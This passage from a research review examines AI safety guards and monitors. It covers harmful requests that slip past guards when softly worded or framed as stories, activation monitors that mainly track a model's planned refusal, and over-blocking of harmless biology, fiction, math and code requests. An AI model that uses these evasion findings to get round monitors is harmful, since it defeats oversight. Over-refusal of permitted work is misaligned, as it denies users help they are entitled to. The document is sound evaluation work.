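The random direction shows that disturbing the activations by this amount does not by itself cause the flags. It would have been a poor control at higher strengths, because at α = 2 random pushes began to damage the model, and the flag rate fell to 7%.

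Removing the harm component tests whether explicitness works only by raising the harm reading. With that component removed, the reading barely changed, but about half of the effect remained at the two middle strengths. Some of the effect must therefore come from something other than a higher harm reading. Karne concedes that harm information could still lie along other directions, because safety behaviour in these models does not depend on a single direction.

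For the remaining control, Karne had 450 ordinary chat messages rewritten at the same three levels and computed the direction from those. This direction did nearly as well as the original, so the effect does not require a direction learned from harmful requests. It also raised the harm reading by 3.8 units at full strength, which suggests that explicitness and harm overlap inside the guard. However, the rewriter again had instructions to use charged language at the blunt level, so some of these harmless messages may have sounded hostile.

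The 100% figure overstates the effect of rewording. At full strength, the explicitness push raised the harm reading by 3.3 units, more than the 2.1 units that real rewording produced in the requests whose outcome changed. The half-strength push was a closer match, raising the reading by 2.4 units, and the guard's flag rate at that setting was still 91%.

Karne steered only harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the same push would also make Qwen3Guard flag harmless ones. If it did, the direction might simply drive the guard towards the answer "unsafe". *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) found a similar effect in chat models, where adding a refusal direction made them refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. In real text, explicitness alone is not enough for a flag, since the guard flags only about 1% of harmless messages in their original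 wording.

Karne describes the test as consistent with the explanation but not proof of it. The test covers only one guard and one way of computing directions, and Karne did not try the push at single layers.

### Do internal monitors add anything to the model's own refusal?

A monitor that reads the target model's activations could be useful if those activations distinguish harmful requests even when the model answers them. Mishra and colleagues tested this idea in October 2026 with 38 activation-based detectors on 15 target models. The detectors were versions of Latent Guard, trained probes and refusal directions. They read activations either at the end of the request or just before the reply.

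The researchers set each detector to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the target model refused, as they had with Llama Guard 3, then counted the harmful prompts the detector caught. The median model refused 4.5% of 536 harmless reworded prompts and 32% of 1,712 harmful ones.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% |
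| Linear probe, end of request | 31% |
| Small neural network probe, end of request | 36% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Word-count classifier, no activations | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifiers, no activations | 33–35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

When applied at the end of the request, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model itself refused in 13 of the 15 models, and it did not catch more in any of them. The trained probes did no better overall than classifiers using sentence embeddings, which are general-purpose numerical summaries of a text. Both learned from 2,000 examples of each class.

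Latent Guard did much better just before the reply, where it beat refusal in 12 models. But the model has largely settled on its response by then, so the detector may be picking up a planned refusal. To check, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, they calculated

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

where π_AB is the AUROC with which A's detector predicts A's own refusals on those prompts, and π_BA is the same for B. If both detectors gave the same score to the same request, then predicting A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 would mean predicting B's with 0.3, and Π would be 0. A positive value means that each detector follows its own model's decision.

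Latent Guard's Π was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. The probability that the model's reply opens with typical refusal words had a Π of 0.49. Of the 38 detectors, those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 percentage points over refusal, while those with a Π of 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points. No detector had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25.

The detectors that outperformed the model's own refusals did so mostly by better detecting its inclination to refuse. Much of their gain came from cases where the model gave a hedged or sanitised reply, which the study's phrase list had counted as an answer. Such a detector can give early warning of a refusal with little compute, but it is a poor check on a model that is fully willing to answer.

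Zhao and colleagues reported that Latent Guard recognised 75% of persuasive harmful prompts on the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But in Mishra and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 ranked persuasive prompts better than Latent Guard did in every model. Different false-alarm rates may explain the conflict. When its threshold was set on plainly worded harmless prompts, Latent Guard also flagged 30% of the harmless reworded ones.

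The activations showed one clear sign of extra information. On persuasive prompts, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a sentence-embedding classifier trained on the same examples, with an advantage in all 15 models. However, the probe did not beat refusal on the whole test set. A separate comparison set the threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words. There, the probe beat refusal by 47 points but flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style.

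Mishra and colleagues accept Karne's account of the misses by detectors at the end of the request, but attribute the misses by detectors just before the reply to the model's decision itself. Their comparison is limited because each threshold depended on about 24 harmless prompts per model, and more accurate refusal labels would probably make the end-of-request detectors look worse.

### What refusal draws on

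Reblitz-Richardson's September 2026 study helps explain why a target model might answer a request it could recognise as wrong. In OLMo-3, whose developer publishes intermediate versions from training, the internal representation of moral content formed during the initial training on text. Refusal came later, and the direction that controls it had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the earlier model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

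The copying experiment described earlier measured how much moral judgement and refusal each use this moral content. Copying 16 components of this content between paired requests reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. These results would fit Karne's finding if soft wording weakens the harm cue but leaves most of the moral content intact.

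The evidence for a difference between judgement and refusal is suggestive at best, because it comes from only 42 pairs and the 95% interval for a related measure of the gap (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of requests with the most harmful stated intentions, which makes it a poor choice for studying refusal.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the exception mentioned earlier, copying moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusals and 79% of the effect on judgements. Yet Llama Guard 3, which Meta built on Llama-3.1-8B, was the guard most sensitive to wording in Karne's tests. Even if a target model uses broad moral content when it refuses, a guard from the same family may not.

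### Shortcut learning

Guards may learn to rely on how explicit a request is through shortcut learning, in which a model uses a feature that predicts the labels in its training data but is not what those labels are meant to capture. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a model's decisions can come to depend entirely on such a feature, even if it is an accident of the data set. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that how easily a feature can be extracted also matters. In its experiments, even small neural networks relied too much on an easily extracted feature when one that was harder to extract predicted the labels better.

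Guards may rely on explicit wording, which is easy to detect. The public collections that Karne drew on contained very few indirect requests. If guards learned from similar collections, explicit wording would have predicted the "unsafe" label almost as well as harm did. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes the same problem in models trained to resist prompt injection. If the training data lacks harmless examples that resemble attacks, training does not penalise a model for judging prompts by their wording.

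Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced a different shortcut in a guard's verdicts to its training data. WildGuard's training set contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. When the researchers added refusal language to harmful answers and left the rest unchanged, WildGuard changed its verdict from harmful to harmless on 38% of them. Adding unrelated sentences reversed the verdict on less than 1%. Two guards whose training data contained a wider variety of safe answers reversed their verdicts on only 5% to 6% when refusal language was added.

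In seven guards, the researchers then suppressed a small set of internal components associated with this shortcut. The average reversal rate fell from 16% to 3%, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. These components are therefore at least part of the shortcut's cause. Karne did not measure how explicit the guards' own training examples were, so Karne's account of explicitness lacks the first step in this chain.

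### Keywords, memorised benchmarks and ambiguous requests

A simpler explanation is that guards look for particular words. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that guards often rely too heavily on keywords that happen to correlate with training labels. Probes can have the same fault. *The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) reports that their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after telltale words were removed, so the probes must have ranked most harmful prompts below harmless ones.

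In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes also respond to sentence patterns. They trained probes that were over 98% accurate on familiar data, then replaced the harmful content in requests with harmless content while keeping the grammar, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the new requests as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased these harmless requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. A simple word-count classifier was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original data, but harmful keywords cannot explain why the probes flagged requests that didn't contain them.

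A pure keyword account also doesn't fit the text guards that Karne tested. At the usual threshold, they flagged between 0% and 4% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which contain alarming words such as "kill" in innocent senses. A guard that only looked for such words would have flagged far more, although developers may have trained against XSTest, since it is public. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on a guard for unfinished answers, found that the guard's most useful internal features corresponded to specific unsafe concepts instead of generic keywords. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about target models that refuse cybersecurity staff. Keywords predicted these refusals only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.57), and sentence embeddings predicted them much better (0.83).

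Classifiers could also score highly on blunt requests by memorising benchmark prompts, the contamination problem discussed earlier. But Claude wrote 312 of the 647 blunt versions specifically for the study. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard each flagged 99% of all the blunt versions, so each must have flagged at least 97% of the new ones. Memorising exact prompts cannot explain that result. Familiarity with the subjects and with the usual style of benchmark prompts still could, and familiarity with the style is hard to separate from reliance on explicitness.

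Some indirect requests may be ambiguous, in which case lower scores would be reasonable. Karne repeated the test, counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label towards a flag as well as "unsafe". At the same false-alarm rate, leaks rose from 245 to 290 of the 344. If the guard had scored these requests as borderline, counting the extra label should have reduced the leaks. Ordinary messages evidently get that label too, which raises the threshold needed to hold the false-alarm rate steady.

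Ambiguity is probably still part of the cause, since an indirect request lacks the evidence that a declared criminal purpose provides. But it cannot be the whole cause, because the explicitness direction computed from harmless messages contained no evidence of a criminal purpose and still raised Qwen3Guard's flag rate from 26% to 70% at half strength.

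## Observations of guards in working products and specialist fields

The tests described so far used requests already labelled harmful or harmless, but nobody labels the requests that users type into a working product. A developer can count the requests that its guard flags, but a harmful request that gets past the guard looks like any other conversation, so developers rarely discover the misses. Developers also choose which figures to publish. As a result, there is much better evidence on how often working guards block people than on how often softly worded requests get past them.

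### Block rates on Claude's traffic

Anthropic has published several production figures for its guards, called Constitutional Classifiers. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38% on 5,000 random conversations from Free and Pro users of Claude.ai.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, presented a two-stage successor. A probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange, and a separate classifier rechecks anything suspicious. In December 2025, the researchers ran the system as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real requests without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 of the rechecked exchanges ended in a flag.

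Both versions cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few people ask about these, which helps keep the rate low. The 0.05% also includes both harmful and harmless queries, so the system would wrongly block at most that share of queries. The figure doesn't show how many requests for weapons the system missed.

Most of the apparent drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, which Cunningham and colleagues present as a large improvement, does not come from the new design. Their comparison table gives the previous generation a rate of 0.073% on production traffic. The units also differ, since the 2025 figure is per conversation, and a conversation with many queries has more chances to trigger a flag.

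Some users can also have a much higher block rate than the average. The researchers found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist would probably have more than one in 2,000 queries blocked.

Anthropic paid testers to look for misses. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to find a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight weapons questions. They found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight. This is good evidence that a general-purpose bypass is hard to find, but it does not show how often one indirect question from an ordinary user gets through, because the testers were attempting a much harder task.

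### Google's probes for Gemini

Google uses probes in Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that read only the user's input and compared them with Gemini models prompted to act as guards.

The harmless test prompts included coding requests from real users, with personal information removed, and security questions that resemble attacks. Security experts selected the plain attack requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro then retold each attack as part of a story, and an automatic grader checked that the story still drew a harmful answer.

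| Error rate | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks retold as stories, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

All three missed at least twice as many attacks when a story surrounded them, and the probe missed five times as many. This agrees with Karne's results on indirect requests, and it comes from a developer testing the kind of guard it deploys. However, the story makes the attacks longer and adds a fictional setting, as well as making them less explicit.

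The difference between the first two rows is partly deliberate. When choosing the probe's threshold, the researchers gave a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a harmless security question. They considered it acceptable to flag security questions occasionally, so security staff have harmless requests flagged more often than other users do.

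All these figures come from test sets, so they do not measure the block rate for live Gemini traffic or how often real attackers use stories.

### Claude Fable 5 and deliberately broad blocking

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. These safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead and the user is notified. A flag therefore disrupts the user less than an outright refusal would.

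The 5% is not comparable with the 0.05% for the weapons classifiers because it counts sessions instead of queries and covers far more subjects. It is also an average, so the rate can be much higher on some tasks. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reported a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench, and said that independent evaluators could not fully test the model because its classifiers kept intervening.

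Many of these interventions were deliberate rather than recognition errors. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch, including many it considered almost certainly harmless, because it judged that beneficial and dangerous biology were difficult to distinguish and that missing a dangerous query could be catastrophic. If a student lost access to Fable 5 over a homework question, the guard was working as intended.

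In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. The new version still diverts virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers gained much less than patients and students. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier became more accurate or just more permissive.

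In *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026), Anthropic promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also changed its policy to let the new model search for software vulnerabilities. This permitted some requests that the old guard had correctly flagged, so the fall in interventions reflects the policy change as well as any gain in precision.

Users had complained about being blocked by then. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. This kind of feedback is skewed toward harmless requests that guards block, because nobody complains when a guard passes a harmful one.

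Professionals can apply for fewer restrictions, but Anthropic's help page warns that even approved security users may be blocked from permitted work. The same page prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level of access. Under that rule, a guard should sometimes flag a blunt request that states malicious intent and pass an indirect request for the same security task, if the user has permission to do it. Policy may therefore explain part of the gap in how guards treat overt and implied requests, at least for approved users.

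Text outside the user's message may trigger the intervention. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that the checks on Claude Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A user who sees only the fallback cannot easily find out which text caused it.

### Blocks on fiction

Fiction is a hard case for guards because stories contain crimes, escapes and fights that nobody intends to carry out. Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026), in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, tested models on design tasks for interactive stories, in which the audience influences the plot. Over several attempts, Fable 5's safeguards refused four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content". Two of the four asked for puzzles. The four make up about 9% of the 44 prompts in the benchmark's original text and code tasks.

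Other models had similar problems. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Sonnet 5, serving as a judge, twice refused to rate another model's puzzle.

The researchers got past some refusals by trying again and others by stating that the content was fictional, which a guard cannot check. The study did not test that statement separately from repetition, so trying again may have been enough to change the verdict in those cases too.

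Some refusals had nothing to do with safety. Several reasoning models declined to fill in missing details of a story because that would mean making things up. In a finished product, a user might easily mistake such a refusal for a guard's decision. The benchmark also has too few prompts to estimate a general block rate, and it contains no harmful requests, so it can't show whether guards miss them.

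A block mid-game is more disruptive, because the player is improvising and the story has to continue. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan et al., 2025) describes an AI game master that narrates a fantasy adventure and responds to whatever the player types. One sample plot begins with bandits kidnapping a child, and a filter that reacted to every such event would make the game unplayable. The researchers tested one version with 8 players and later compared two versions with 12. Groups this small can show how players experience the game, but they can't measure how often a filter would interrupt it.

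In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) ran the company's Azure Content Safety service on 3,982 pieces of AI-generated content for six adventure games. The service scores each of violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as 0, 2, 4 or 6. It gave 31.5% of the pieces a violence score above zero.

| Violence score | Pieces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,726 | 68.5% |
| 2 | 1,142 | 28.7% |
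| 4 | 113 | 2.8% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.03% |

A score above zero can be correct, since a battle in a science-fiction story contains violence. The effect on users depends on where the operator sets the limit. Blocking everything that scored above zero would have removed nearly a third of the content, but blocking only content that scored 4 or 6 would have removed 2.9%.

The researchers reviewed and approved all the content, and none of the 8,167 players reported any of it. That suggests the stricter setting would have blocked a lot of acceptable fiction. This is weaker evidence than an independent review, because the researchers were judging their own games and the players had volunteered for them. The service scored generated stories, not users' requests, so the results don't show how it would handle a harmful request presented as fiction.

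### Blocks on ordinary science questions

Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, asked consumer chatbots 73 harmless science questions, worded as a beginner would ask them. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked three (4%), which were about storing protein samples and general bacterial growth. In a smaller set of prompts, Claude and Meta's Muse Spark blocked four, and Richter suspected that single keywords triggered the blocks.

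Richter also reported that ChatGPT "overmoderated" more than half of the 73 questions. This figure is much less convincing than the count of blocks, because Richter scored an answer as overmoderated if its text contained no numbers, even though the questions had not asked for any. An answer can lack numbers because the model gave a short explanation, and Richter noted that ChatGPT often supplied correct images alongside the text.

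A tester cannot be certain that a guard produced even the clear blocks, because a chatbot's refusal doesn't show whether it came from a classifier or the model itself. With only three blocks in 73 questions, the true block rate for questions like these could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

### Hosted platforms at their strictest settings

Companies that build on a cloud provider's models often use the provider's built-in filters. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025, with every filter at its strictest setting and the same language model on each platform. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products.

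| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked on input (of 1,000) | Harmful prompts blocked on input (of 123) | Harmful answers blocked on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 (53%) | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 112 (91%) | 1 |
| 3 | 131 | 114 (92%) | 0 |

Platform 3 caught only two more harmful prompts than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless ones. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were on mathematics questions and 25 were on requests to review computer code. Each platform blocked at least one harmless code review request.

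Unit 42 tested the output filters separately, with the input filters off, and they caught almost nothing. It attributes this largely to the language model, which often refused by itself and left the filters nothing harmful to block. The low counts therefore don't measure how often the filters miss harmful output. The rates for the input filters probably include some of the redundant catches that Karne described.

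Unit 42 named role-play and indirect requests as notable causes of misses, but it did not compare those prompts with plainer versions of the same requests. All 123 harmful prompts came from JailbreakBench, and the team kept only those that had already worked as jailbreaks, so they are not a representative sample of what customers type. The platforms may have changed considerably since March 2025.

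### Biology tasks that guards misread

In biology, a request can be dangerous because of its technical content even if its wording is ordinary. The biotechnology software company LatchBio had earlier found that commercial systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine biology questions more often than questions with a hidden risk. It could not tell which layer of each system had refused. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* (2026) therefore tested six openly available guards without a target model, running 33 red-team tasks and 40 routine research tasks three times each and taking the majority verdict.

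Llama Guard 4 flagged the most red-team tasks, 76%, but also 55% of the routine ones. With samples this small, a 21-point gap is close to what chance could produce. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard flagged 9% of the red-team tasks and 12% of the routine ones. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the rates were 24% and 28%.

Shieldstral, a new guard from Mistral, returns a score and lets the user set the threshold. No threshold reliably separated red-team tasks from routine ones, because the guard tended to score the routine tasks as more dangerous (AUROC 0.41).

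The guards also often gave the wrong reasons for flagging a task. Qwen3Guard classified a malaria-control task as sexual content, and Llama Guard 4 classified an Ebola diagnostic test as abuse of a code interpreter. Across all runs, Llama Guard 4 cited its category for indiscriminate weapons 34 times on routine research but only 3 times on red-team tasks. It caught most of the red-team tasks under the code category, apparently because they contained scripts or data files. A developer who looked only at its 76% recall would not notice the wrong categories.

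The reasoning of the gpt-oss-safeguard guard usually mentioned dual use, which was the right issue, but in 84% of runs on red-team tasks it still concluded that the request was legitimate. On routine tasks, the guard's reasoning was longer for wrong verdicts than for correct ones.

Gaps in the guards' policies explain some of the misses. Four of the guards used their own built-in policies, and only Llama Guard 4's names biological weapons. But LatchBio gave Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard a written biosecurity policy, and neither caught more than 24% of the red-team tasks. Those two guards probably lacked the specialist knowledge needed to detect the danger. That is a different failure from missing a request because of its polite or moral wording, so the results are not evidence about framing.

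The test has other weaknesses. LatchBio wrote the tasks itself, and nobody knows how often real users send anything like them. It also pasted long biological data files into the guards' input, which sometimes made WildGuard produce meaningless text. Some of the published numbers conflict. LatchBio gives Nemotron an overall accuracy of about 28%, but Nemotron's rates on the two kinds of task imply about 52%. The general finding that none of these guards reliably separated the two kinds of task does not depend on the overall accuracy figure.

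### Advice to refugees

A guard for a humanitarian service may have to check whether advice is correct, which it often cannot do from the text alone. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes work at Mozilla.ai on chatbot answers to refugees and asylum seekers. Native speakers had evaluated 120 pairs of scenarios in five languages, and the team turned the recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals, into policies for guards.

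Guards that read only text often approved answers containing facts they could not check, such as whether an aid organisation existed or a law was still in force. They also gave different scores depending on whether the same policy was written in English or Farsi.

The team then gave a language model guard access to tools such as web search. In a demonstration with 35 conference participants, its verdicts agreed with those of a version without tools 90% of the time. In one case, the search revealed a factual error that the other version had missed, and the verdict changed from a pass to borderline. The participants chose their own scenarios, so the agreement rate may not hold for real requests from refugees, and it doesn't show that either version was right.

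## The trade-off between catching more and blocking too much

Lowering a guard's threshold makes it flag more of the harmful requests that are softly worded, but also more harmless requests. How many harmless requests it flags for each additional harmful one depends on how rare harmful requests are and how well the guard's scores separate them from harmless ones.

### A million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 0.5% are harmful. That makes 5,000 harmful requests and 995,000 harmless ones. A guard with 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate correctly flags 2,500 requests and wrongly flags 9,950, so about four in five of its flags are mistakes.

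If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Each row below changes one number and leaves the other two alone.

| Change | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 9,950 | 20% |
| Recall of 90% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 2,500 | 995 | 72% |
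| False-positive rate of 10% | 2,500 | 99,500 | 2% |
| 5% of requests harmful | 25,000 | 9,500 | 72% |
| 0.05% of requests harmful | 250 | 9,995 | 2% |

Raising recall to 90% helps much less than cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. Email filters have the same problem. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting phishing, a 1% false-positive rate sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts.

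A 1% rate of wrong flags on harmless messages in one dataset may not hold in another. When Karne applied thresholds set on WildChat to a second collection of chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the harmless messages. In the example above, that would mean roughly 20,000 to 36,000 wrong flags instead of 9,950.

### How far a looser threshold helps

In practice, recall and the false-positive rate rise and fall together. Karne measured this by setting each guard's threshold to give false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt version but answered them in a softer one. The table shows how many of these "flipped" requests leaked at each setting.

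| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 309 | 294 | 272 |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 164 | 103 | 85 |
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 133 | 80 | 39 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 323 | 162 | 112 | 108 | 108 |

At a 10% false-positive rate, the guards still let through 37% of the flipped requests on average. Karne concludes that loosening the threshold does not close the gap. Llama Guard 3 raises the average considerably because it lets through 79%; without it, the average is 22%. WildGuard lets through 11%.

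Loosening the threshold helps some guards more than others because it doesn't change how a guard ranks messages. If a guard scores a harmful request below many harmless ones, any threshold low enough to catch it will flag those too. Llama Guard 3 has this problem with indirect requests. Its AUROC on them is 0.70, so it scores a random ordinary message above a random indirect request 30% of the time. WildGuard ranks indirect requests much better, so loosening its threshold recovers most of its misses.

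gpt-oss-safeguard reached a limit of its own. Its scores are so bunched that its actual false-positive rates at the last two settings were 4.0% and 7.2%. The extra false alarms between those settings caught no additional flipped requests.

Reading the target model's activations doesn't avoid the problem. Even with the threshold loosened to a 10% false-positive rate, a harm score based on Gemma's activations missed half of the indirect requests that Gemma answers, compared with 14% of those it refuses.

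Even with WildGuard, each additional harmful request caught means wrongly blocking more harmless requests than the one before. The next table applies WildGuard's results to the million requests, assuming that all 5,000 harmful ones resemble Karne's flipped requests.

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Wrong flags | Extra wrong flags per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 670 | 995 | |
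| 1% | 2,430 | 9,950 | 5 |
| 2% | 3,070 | 19,900 | 16 |
| 5% | 3,840 | 49,750 | 39 |
| 10% | 4,430 | 99,500 | 83 |

Real traffic also contains blunt requests, nearly all of which WildGuard already catches at the 1% setting. Loosening the threshold further would therefore add fewer catches than the table shows, but just as many false alarms.

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) propose a more general rule that any attempt to reduce missed harm must make a system less useful or less convenient. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guards, and they present the rule as a hypothesis. The rule holds when a developer moves one guard's threshold, but not when the developer switches guards. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard 3 1B and ShieldGemma-2B each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4%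 of harmless clinical queries, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. Switching from Llama Guard to ShieldGemma would have prevented most of the wrong blocks without a large loss of recall.

### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

Ordinary chat messages are an easy test of over-refusal because few of them resemble harmful requests. Researchers therefore also use harmless prompts designed to look suspicious.

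*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such questions, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types. Some use an alarming word in an innocent sense. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, a historical event, or the private details of a fictional character. The test also includes 200 harmful counterparts, made by changing the original questions as little as possible, so that a model that answers everything cannot score well overall.

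Researchers read every response to 250 harmless questions and classified it as a full answer, a full refusal or a mixture. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the questions and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 16 questions, and 13 of those asked for a fictional character's private details. The researchers concluded that models were overreacting to particular words.

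XSTest is a good check for that fault, but it is small and now fairly easy. A guard that flags none of its 250 questions could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5% on similar questions. The prompts are also all one-sentence English questions, so the test contains no long explanations or stories.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *OR-Bench* to produce 80,000 prompts. They had a language model with few safety restrictions write harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrite each one as five prompts that should be harmless but might still be refused. A prompt generally entered the benchmark if at least two of three other models judged it safe. A harder subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts to expose models that answer everything.

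Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89). This compares different models, so it doesn't prove that making a given model safer must make it refuse more harmless requests. Newer models generally refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors.

Some of OR-Bench's "harmless" prompts are probably harmful. In a comparison with expert labels, the panel of judges accepted 16% of harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the candidates were harmful, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be too, or roughly 1,450 of the 80,000. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, since models are more likely to refuse prompts that really are harmful. If a guard correctly flagged one of these prompts, it would count as a false alarm.

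Cui and colleagues also told the rewriting model not to use fictional or theoretical framings, because its early attempts often just presented the same crime as part of a film. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how a guard treats novelists. Its prompts also poorly represent sincere moral questions, since all of them began as harmful requests.

Neither test has a category for moral questions, such as the earlier one about keeping an abandoned bicycle, or for accounts from people who were harmed. A mild example of the latter is "Someone stole my bicycle last night. Was it my fault for using a cheap lock?"

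Neither user wants help with a theft, but both messages discuss theft in moral language. A guard could get a perfect score on XSTest and OR-Bench and still block them. If a developer lowers the guard's blocking threshold to catch more morally framed requests, sincere messages in the same style may be among the first to be wrongly flagged.

In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a moderation model flagged a harmless statement that somebody had made about themselves, while OLMo-2-7B passed a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. One example of each error cannot show how common either is. Researchers would need around 1,500 harmless moral questions and personal accounts to estimate a false-positive rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point.

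### Severity levels and adjustable strictness

Some guards rate severity instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels for a model's answers, from 0 (safe) to 4, in each of 11 topics. For invasions of privacy, a level 1 answer only discusses the subject, level 2 gives general instructions, level 3 gives detailed instructions, and level 4 gives instructions that someone could act on directly. A children's service could block everything from level 1 upwards, while a service for security researchers might start blocking at level 3.

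Yin and colleagues tested existing guards on 988 answers whose levels people had checked:

| Share of harmful answers detected | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10% | 46% | 77% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 7% | 50% | 86% | 83% |
| ShieldGemma | 15% | 70% | 94% | 94% |
| BingoGuard | 19% | 75% | 95% | 97% |

The low figures for level 1 partly reflect decisions about what counts as unsafe. Yin and colleagues left level 1 answers out when training BingoGuard to label answers safe or unsafe, because including them lowered its scores on other benchmarks. This may be because those benchmarks count such answers as safe.

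An ordinary guard's score is a poor measure of severity. Llama Guard 3 gave the harmful answers at every severity level an average "unsafe" probability above 0.9, so raising its threshold would not reliably let the mildest answers through first. BingoGuard predicts the level as a separate task and reached an average F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o with five examples. Human annotators agreed only moderately on the levels (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement).

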